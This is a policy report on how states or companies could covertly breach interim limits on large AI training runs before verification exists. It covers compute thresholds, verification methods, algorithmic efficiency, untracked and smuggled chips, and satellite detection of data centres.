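# Covert breaches of interim limits on large AI training runs before verification exists

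## Limits on large training runs and the time before they can be checked

A modern AI model is produced by a training run, a long computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's numerical weights until it performs well on its training data. Using the finished model is called inference. Some researchers and company heads want states or companies to temporarily limit the largest training runs because they fear that the resulting models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control. An interim agreement would commit the parties to such limits until a fuller agreement with its own checks replaced it. A covert breach is a violation that a party hides while claiming to comply. Interim agreements are unusually vulnerable to covert breaches because the parties make them before anyone has built the means to check compliance.

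As far as public sources show, no binding limit on training runs existed anywhere in early December 2026. Evidence on how such a limit might fail therefore comes from proposals, models, open-source measurement, voluntary company pauses, and older arms agreements that governments signed before they could fully check compliance.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, calls AI development large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. According to the paper, the leading developers were already near hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Most proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a run is prohibited or reportable. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on real numbers. A run's total is the number of chips, times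 the maximum speed of each, times the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, times the duration. For example, 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 990 trillion FLOP per second, perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% of full speed. Half as many chips reach the same total in twice the time, so a violator willing to wait can use a smaller site.

Baker and colleagues and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, both build their schemes on accounting for AI chips, because chips are physical objects and large training runs need thousands of them. The other inputs to training are harder to monitor. Data and algorithms fit into very little space, so outsiders have almost nothing to count. Electricity use is easier to detect, but electricity has many other uses. One known weakness of counting chips is that the best consumer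 graphics cards, as Harack and colleagues note, come close to specialised AI chips in ability. Another is that algorithms improve and chips get faster, so a given capability needs fewer chips each year. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely, which is a worse problem for a permanent treaty than for a temporary one.

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does, and verification means using that information, under agreed procedures, to judge whether the party complies. Many writers blur the two (Harack and colleagues use "verification" for both), but much of the difficulty of an unchecked agreement is in getting from the first to the second. A state can photograph a new data centre from orbit and estimate its power supply without anyone's permission. Arms-control diplomats use the term "national technical means" for the satellites, sensors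 and signals intelligence that make this possible. But a photograph doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues write of a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining its use, and Harack and colleagues conclude that methods a state can apply alone are of limited use for judging computations.

### What full verification would consist of

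In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, organisations with large amounts of AI computing declare what they own and what they did with it. A Verifier, perhaps a rival government or an international body, then tries to confirm four claims:

- the declared work took place as described;
- none of it broke the rules;
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
- no large cluster exists that its owner left out.

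If all four claims are true, no large prohibited run can have happened. A rational violator cheats where detection is least likely, so the scheme is only as effective as its weakest check. If the chance of catching a secret run inside a declared building is 95% and the chance of finding a hidden building is 20%, the violator hides a building, and the chance of detection is about 20%. A violator could also split the work across several places, so Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as checking each claim against half the overall limit.

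Chip records are one kind of evidence that can help reveal hidden clusters. The Verifier follows random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction and confirms where they are and who owns them. Chips sold before the records began are harder to account for because someone has to trace them afterwards.

Other methods measure what the chips do. On-chip verification relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then use a secret key inside the chip to sign certificates showing which code and data produced which model. Off-chip verification puts separate devices around the chips. Network taps copy a sample of the traffic between chips, and analog sensors record physical quantities such as power draw. The Verifier uses the power readings to estimate how much computation a cluster did, then compares the estimate with the declared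 total. A secret second run would make the declared work look unusually slow or its power use too high. However, a small undeclared workload could fall within the estimates' margin of error.

Re-running random segments of the declared work on trusted chips tests whether it is genuine, since the results should roughly match. A party might fabricate results that pass, so this method too needs further testing against forgery.

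Human sources could reveal almost any kind of violation. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work as three separate layers of verification, alongside on-chip features, network taps and analog sensors. They argue that large models take many people to develop. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a violator could pick a small, closely watched team, and fewer people are needed as AI systems take over engineering work. Baker and colleagues rank inspections of suspect sites lower, as a supplement. Inspectors need to know where to go, and the satellites that would direct them may miss a data centre underground or under water.

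Any system for verifying these limits has to examine models and code that their owners regard as commercial or state secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that the parties build and guard jointly. Hardware at the original site first produces a short string, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data. The owner later brings the data to the joint data centre, where checking it against the string shows whether anyone has altered it. Programs that the parties have agreed on then check the data, and only the results leave the building.

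The two reports disagree about what existing hardware can support. Harack and colleagues think a quick start might be possible with confidential computing, a security feature of some current AI chips that lets parties run an agreed program on data neither reveals to the other. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. They cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in comparable Intel and AMD technologies. A state determined to cheat would have far greater resources than the student had. On this evidence, present chip features alone look too weak to support an agreement between rivals.

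### How long the parts would take to build

In their summary, Baker and colleagues rank their verification layers by readiness but give no dates. The human layers could offer some assurance with little preparation, but violators could probably get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Harack and colleagues and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) both give rough time estimates.

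| Part of the system | Estimated time to build |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence work | Little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| Off-chip devices | Perhaps as little as several months (Harack and colleagues) |
| Secure processors and tamper-proof enclosures added to existing chips | 1–3 years (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) |
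| New chips with stronger security, in wide use | 2–5 years (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*); several years (Harack and colleagues) |
| Verification of rules on data-centre computation as a whole | Not possible today; possible after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

These are expert judgments about equipment that nobody has yet built at scale. The figure of several months looks like a best case. Harack and colleagues acknowledge many open questions about how much network devices would cost and how long they would take. Baker and colleagues say that narrow error margins may require a sensor or tap on every data-centre chip, which means millions of devices. Replacing insecure chips outright would be slower and more expensive. By their estimate, four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

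The estimates also depend on someone starting the work. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, most of the specific research problems on their list were getting little or no attention. They mention $4.1 million in grants during 2024 for one prominent family of hardware proposals, which is very little compared with the size of the industry the hardware would monitor. Governments that wanted a limit next year would probably have to begin with declarations, satellites and human sources, and wait one to five years for trustworthy measurement of the computing itself.

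### Covert breach, breakout and honest dispute

During that wait, a worrying sign could mean a covert breach, a breakout or an honest dispute. In a covert breach, the violator needs secrecy throughout, because its advantage lasts only while the others keep to the limit. A breakout is an open and rapid departure from the limit. A state might gather chips for permitted uses, then announce its withdrawal and begin a prohibited run the same day. It would have to hide only the preparation, and perhaps not even that. An honest dispute involves no cheating. If a company trains a model to just below the threshold and then improves it in three later steps, its own government may count four permitted runs while another government counts one prohibited run.

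Baker and colleagues also describe a party that declares its work truthfully and hopes the Verifier will not notice that the work breaks a rule. They raise the problem of a company that violates the limit without its government's knowledge, and suggest requiring host governments to report violations on their territory, so that a failure to report becomes a sign of complicity.

From outside, many of these cases begin with the same evidence, such as a large, unexplained new building. Baker and colleagues would have the Verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular point, demand more intrusive checks, demand that certain clusters stop temporarily, and finally impose partial penalties. Under an agreement without verification procedures, a party can do little more than ask for clarification, and even that requires a channel that both sides will answer.

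### Where Washington and Beijing stood in late 2026

The United States and China took a first step towards such a channel in September 2026, at a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The quoted passages contain no limit on development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

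US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American plans on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the channel was still not working, according to people briefed on the preparations who spoke to Reuters and were cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials.

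Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff (2026) reported that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a broader version, in which Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding. The next day Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would begin. Nothing the two governments had made public by early December committed either to slowing AI development.

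The US government's stated objection to restraint is that the country would lose its lead in AI. According to The Straits Times, Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as quoted by VOA, while also saying that "we have to watch it". Some members of Congress disagree. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

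Beijing objects to the motives behind proposals to slow AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao interprets this as a response to how the proposals were framed, which leaves open China's position on any particular mechanism. Amodei's essay also proposed measures to keep the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive disadvantages of such a package along with its safety benefits.

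Two senior Chinese advisers have gone further than the ministry, though neither was announcing government policy. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a state-linked strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace.

 

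The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays both men's remarks from the South China Morning Post and describes the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen. Gong wanted the two governments to make the channel usable by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report. Better verification would not by itself remove either government's objection, since Washington wants to stay ahead and Beijing suspects that a slowdown would keep it behind. The two countries' leaders are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

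## How much computing a prohibited run needs, and what the limit leaves out

If Washington and Beijing did agree to limit training runs, the number they chose would determine how much hardware a violator had to hide. As a formula, the size of a run is:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. At 990 trillion FLOP per second and 40% utilisation (the share of full speed achieved in practice), it performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips, or about 290 days on 10,000. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29 days on 1,000 chips, or five years on 16.

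*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW). At that ratio, the month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs a site of about 100 MW, and the month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable only above roughly 10 MW, so the choice of threshold also affects how likely outsiders are to find the site.

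A violator who spreads a run over the whole of an 18-month interim agreement needs about 5,300 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 53 to reach 10²⁴. Each extension of the agreement gives a small hidden cluster more time to reach the limit.

Lower-precision arithmetic can also shorten a run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years instead of five. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers behind the 990 trillion figure. Their paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Under the treaty, a run's official total is the number of operations it performs or their 16-bit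 equivalent, whichever is higher, so lower precision saves a violator time but doesn't reduce the total.

### Thresholds in published proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or for verifying them. Four specify a threshold: the proposal by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). The table gives the thresholds as Koopmanschap and Barten list them. The last column shows the results of the formula above at 40% utilisation.

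| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above | H100-equivalents that reach the prohibited total in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ FLOP for later training stages | 10²² FLOP; clusters of 16 H100s | About 325 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | About 3,250 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second; changes that make an existing model more capable | About 325,000 |
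| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | About 325,000 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, which is less definite than the table suggests.

Limits on processing speed can matter more than limits on total computation. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path*, 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, is the full speed of about 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a system of that size would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a system at that limit would reach the same total in about 290 days.

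According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the computation used to train the most demanding models was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 months. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore mostly affect models larger than those that existed when the report came out. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit repeating training runs that companies have already completed. Scher and colleagues estimate, for example, that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model.

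The limit is set low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms. Limiting what models can do would be preferable, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The limit therefore uses computation as a substitute, which both sides can define and count.

A high threshold suits an agreement without inspectors because a violator would need so many chips for so long that the run would be hard to conceal. Members of a research group that favours a long pause make this point in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (2026). They expect that going significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra, a leading model of late 2026, would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They concede that an evader training a small model on one computer might be impossible to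 detect. The drawback of a high threshold is that it keeps more capable models legal, and the models it allows become more capable as algorithms improve.

### How the computation needed falls during an interim period

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better training methods and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If that requirement falls threefold each year, after 18 months it is about a fifth of its original level (3 to the power of 1.5 is about 5). If it falls sixfold each year, it is about a fifteenth. A model that needed 100,000 chips for a month when the parties signed would then need about 19,000 chips for a month in the slower case and 6,800 in the faster one.

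Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, writes that it may become possible to train dangerous models below the threshold without breaking any rule. It may also become possible to train them on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. The parties would have to lower the threshold to prohibit dangerous training below its current level, but that would make monitoring harder because monitors would have to find smaller sites.

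Estimates of the actual rate vary enormously. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), collects most of the main ones, including Ho and colleagues (2024), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest headline figure.

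| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Fall over 18 months at the central rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times (95% interval 1.5 to 64) | About 5 times |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times (95% interval 2 to 40) | About 5 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times (2 to 50 across groups of models) | About 15 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) | About 32 times |
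| MIRI, headline figure | 60 times | About 465 times |

Part of the disagreement is about method. For each of a series of capability levels, MIRI took the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them, and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the requirement fell. It then averaged these rates, using subjective weights, to get its headline figure. Many of the lines rest on very few models. According to Epoch AI, one line implies a 30,000-fold improvement in a year, which nobody should take literally. The essay's overall guess is lower than the figure in its title, at 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

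The statistical models have different weaknesses. Ho says one of his papers assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Companies also train models to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure capability, which inflates the apparent gains. Few companies publish how much computation they use in the later stages of training, so every estimate captures those stages badly.

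If a limit stopped training runs from growing, developers would lose some efficiency gains, because some methods help more at larger scales. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from companies using more computation. Their experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

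Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that with runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 8. Over 18 months, that is an improvement of about 2.6 times instead of almost 5. Nearly all of the progress at the slower rate came from the switch to transformers, so the rate without it would be much lower. But 10¹⁸ FLOP is a millionth of the strictest threshold in the proposals, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from small experiments to runs of 10²³ FLOP. These figures are therefore not a reliable forecast of progress under a limit, though they are a good reason to doubt the high estimates.

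The right estimate also depends on what the violator wants. The highest rates describe catching up with existing models, which is easier because newcomers can copy methods and learn from the older models' outputs. A state that wants to get ahead of others has less to copy, so rates of 3 to 10 times a year seem more plausible than 60. At those rates, the computing needed would fall by roughly 5 to 30 times over 18 months. Even a fivefold fall is enough to make a threshold out of date before a fuller agreement is ready.

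Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. A discovery of that size during an interim agreement might give the parties little warning, and a violator that made it in secret would have strong reason not to disclose it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the threshold. The panel would lower it when a model matches earlier performance with less computation. In the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body can change the threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless a council of the United States and China approves it. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction.

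Governments could also slow the improvement itself. Barnett thinks they would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Otherwise developers can keep finding better methods and save them for later. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this stock of unused progress an overhang. A company that breaks the limit, or waits for it to end, could then catch up very quickly with where it would have been without the limit. A limit on runs alone leaves this research legal, even though the research makes breaking the limit later more rewarding.

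### What counts as a run

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's parameters through a learning method. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over training settings. A narrower definition would leave developers several ways to make models more capable without breaking the rule.

**Later training stages.** Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of data, then improve it in post-training, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Post-training has become a major source of progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pre-trained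 models into an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers.

A limit on pre-training alone would have a serious gap because it would not cover post-training or inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on pre-training but allows that future agreements may need to focus on later stages or on inference. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which about 100 H100-equivalents would reach in a month. Their proposal's definitions and its article on training leave open whether several post-training runs on one model count together, so governments could honestly disagree about how many runs had taken place.

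**Learning from another model's outputs.** In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a more capable one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities, and Epoch AI reports that training it took only 3% as much computation. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's training. A distilled model can therefore stay well below the threshold while benefiting from a run far above it.

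A simple FLOP limit permits distillation from a larger model. Adding the larger model's computation to the total would close this gap on paper, but then any model that learned from a frontier model would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues would instead check training methods, requiring developers above 10²² FLOP to hand over their code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. That approach depends on inspectors, whom an early interim agreement wouldn't have. Distillation helps a developer reach a level that another model has already reached, but it does much less to improve the best models.

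Models can often solve harder problems if they run for longer. The MIRI draft permits inference on existing models because its drafters don't consider those models catastrophically dangerous. A party can therefore use ten times as much computation to answer questions with an existing model and still comply, even if the answers become much better.

Allowing inference becomes risky if inference can produce dangerous abilities or speed up AI research. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Monitors would then have to watch far more places. But if the dangerous uses need a lot of inference, they may be practical only in big clusters that monitors already watch.

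In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026), William Fithian and Wesley Holliday propose chips that run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed to train new ones. Their plan would keep inference legal while stopping frontier training for perhaps ten years. It depends on replacing the chips already in use, so it would help little in the first months of an agreement.

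A model that a developer finishes before the agreement takes effect is legal, so advance notice of a limit gives companies a reason to hurry. Scher and colleagues count any further training of such a model as post-training, which they limit to 10²³ FLOP. They estimated that between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Because many of these models are public, the drafters accept their continued use and try only to prevent large modifications.

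A run that is unfinished when the agreement takes effect is harder to classify. If the partly trained model counts as an existing AI, the developer may add only 10²³ FLOP. If it doesn't, the whole run presumably counts against the limit of 10²⁴. Continuing a frontier run would be a breach either way, but the parties could disagree about smaller runs. The draft also requires a party that discovers a run above the limits to report and stop it, and only the technical body can let it resume.

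**Research exemptions.** The draft allows supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, by special permission, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the technical body considers safe. A developer that used a medical exemption to train a general-purpose model would be in breach, but outsiders would see the same chips and power use as in a permitted run. Before a joint technical body exists, each government might have to grant its own exemptions, and its rival would have to trust both the decision and the description of the work.

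### Limits that do not depend on single runs

Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, propose rules in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that avoid some of these problems. A company could use at most 15% of its computation to make models more capable. In their example, a company that starts at 64% moves most of that computation to serving customers and safety research. Splitting a large run into small ones would not get around the cap, because every experiment counts towards the same total.

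Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest several other rules for American companies. One would require at least 70% of computation to go to outside users and 25% to published safety work. Another would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model's training ends before using it for AI research. The wait would directly restrict a use of inference that a training threshold does not limit. Both rules need auditors with extensive access to the companies, so they would be hard to apply between rival states that had not yet agreed on inspections.

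In a post on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead proposed common limits based partly on the finished model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts the next piece of text, with lower figures meaning better prediction. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should begin, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* (2026).

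A perplexity limit would not go out of date when algorithms became more efficient, because it measures the result of training instead of the computation used. But post-training could continue, and developers could manipulate the score. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to ordinary text containing that letter. To detect subtler tricks, auditors might have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden.

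## Undeclared chips and data centres, and what can find them

Whatever the parties decide to count, a violator can try to keep a run out of the count by using chips or data centres that it has not declared to the other parties. How much it could hide depends first on how many chips outsiders can account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It has located only about 3 million, or 15% of the total, in particular buildings, though it was looking only for very large sites.

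That leaves 4.5 million chips without a named owner. Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of a million H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month, enough to breach even the loosest threshold in the proposals. But a cluster that large would require a single violator to hold all the remaining chips, which is unlikely.

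The accounts are also quite uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under both Oracle and "other" owners. The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten calculate. Epoch AI put the reduction at about 5% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The figure of 20.2 million "chips" therefore probably measures capacity in H100-equivalents, and the number of physical chips may be different.

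The stock of AI chips is also growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026. If 5% of the stock stays unexplained, the cluster that could be built from those chips gets bigger every year.

A fuller agreement would reduce the number of chips unaccounted for, but not to zero. A member of the MIRI team behind the draft treaty guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected even with the treaty's inspections and chip tracking. That number should then fall as chips wear out and monitors find more of them. The estimate is a personal guess, not based on a model. Even 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, though they would need eight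 years to reach 10²⁷. An interim agreement without inspectors would presumably miss more chips.

### How chips go missing

The best-studied source of undeclared chips is smuggling into China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The smugglers are evading those export rules rather than a limit on training, but chips that have already dropped out of the seller's records would be useful for a secret run. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's AI computing capacity.

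Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations alleged had been diverted or were missing. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for false allegations and raised it to account for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000.

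The results agree fairly well, but both calculations depend on numbers that nobody knows. For the calculation based on allegations, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). A true rate of 10% would make the total much larger, while a rate of 80% would mean that most of the smuggling is already public.

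Two unproven cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors did not name Supermicro in the case. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or the gap may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for either.

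Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Researchers who trace individual shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than 1/200 of the $3.2 billion gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and it considers its total almost certainly too low. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two countries record trade, but searching documents for named chips probably catches only a small fraction of the chips smuggled.

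China's own chip production is another source of uncertainty, because chips made and used in China don't appear in another country's customs data. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

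Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that uses only Huawei chips, with computing power equivalent to an estimated 81,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such factories are too large and complex. The more realistic worry is that a known factory makes more chips than its owner reports.

A party could also buy chips legally and store them before it signs. If monitors tracked every new chip after that, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start. An early interim agreement wouldn't have that tracking, so the undeclared stock could keep growing after the party signed.

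### What satellites can see

The most useful feature of a data centre visible in satellite images is the cooling equipment on its outside, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that has to be removed from the building. The table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates.

| Size of site in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide above that power |
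|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | About 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

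Joshua Clymer built an image classifier to pick out data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Four misses are weak evidence that small sites can't be found, because a classifier that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW detection limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centres. If someone is, they write, outsiders cannot fully rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the largest of these would be difficult.

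Satellites are much better at following a known site than at finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. The builder reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Someone checking a construction pause could make the same comparison.

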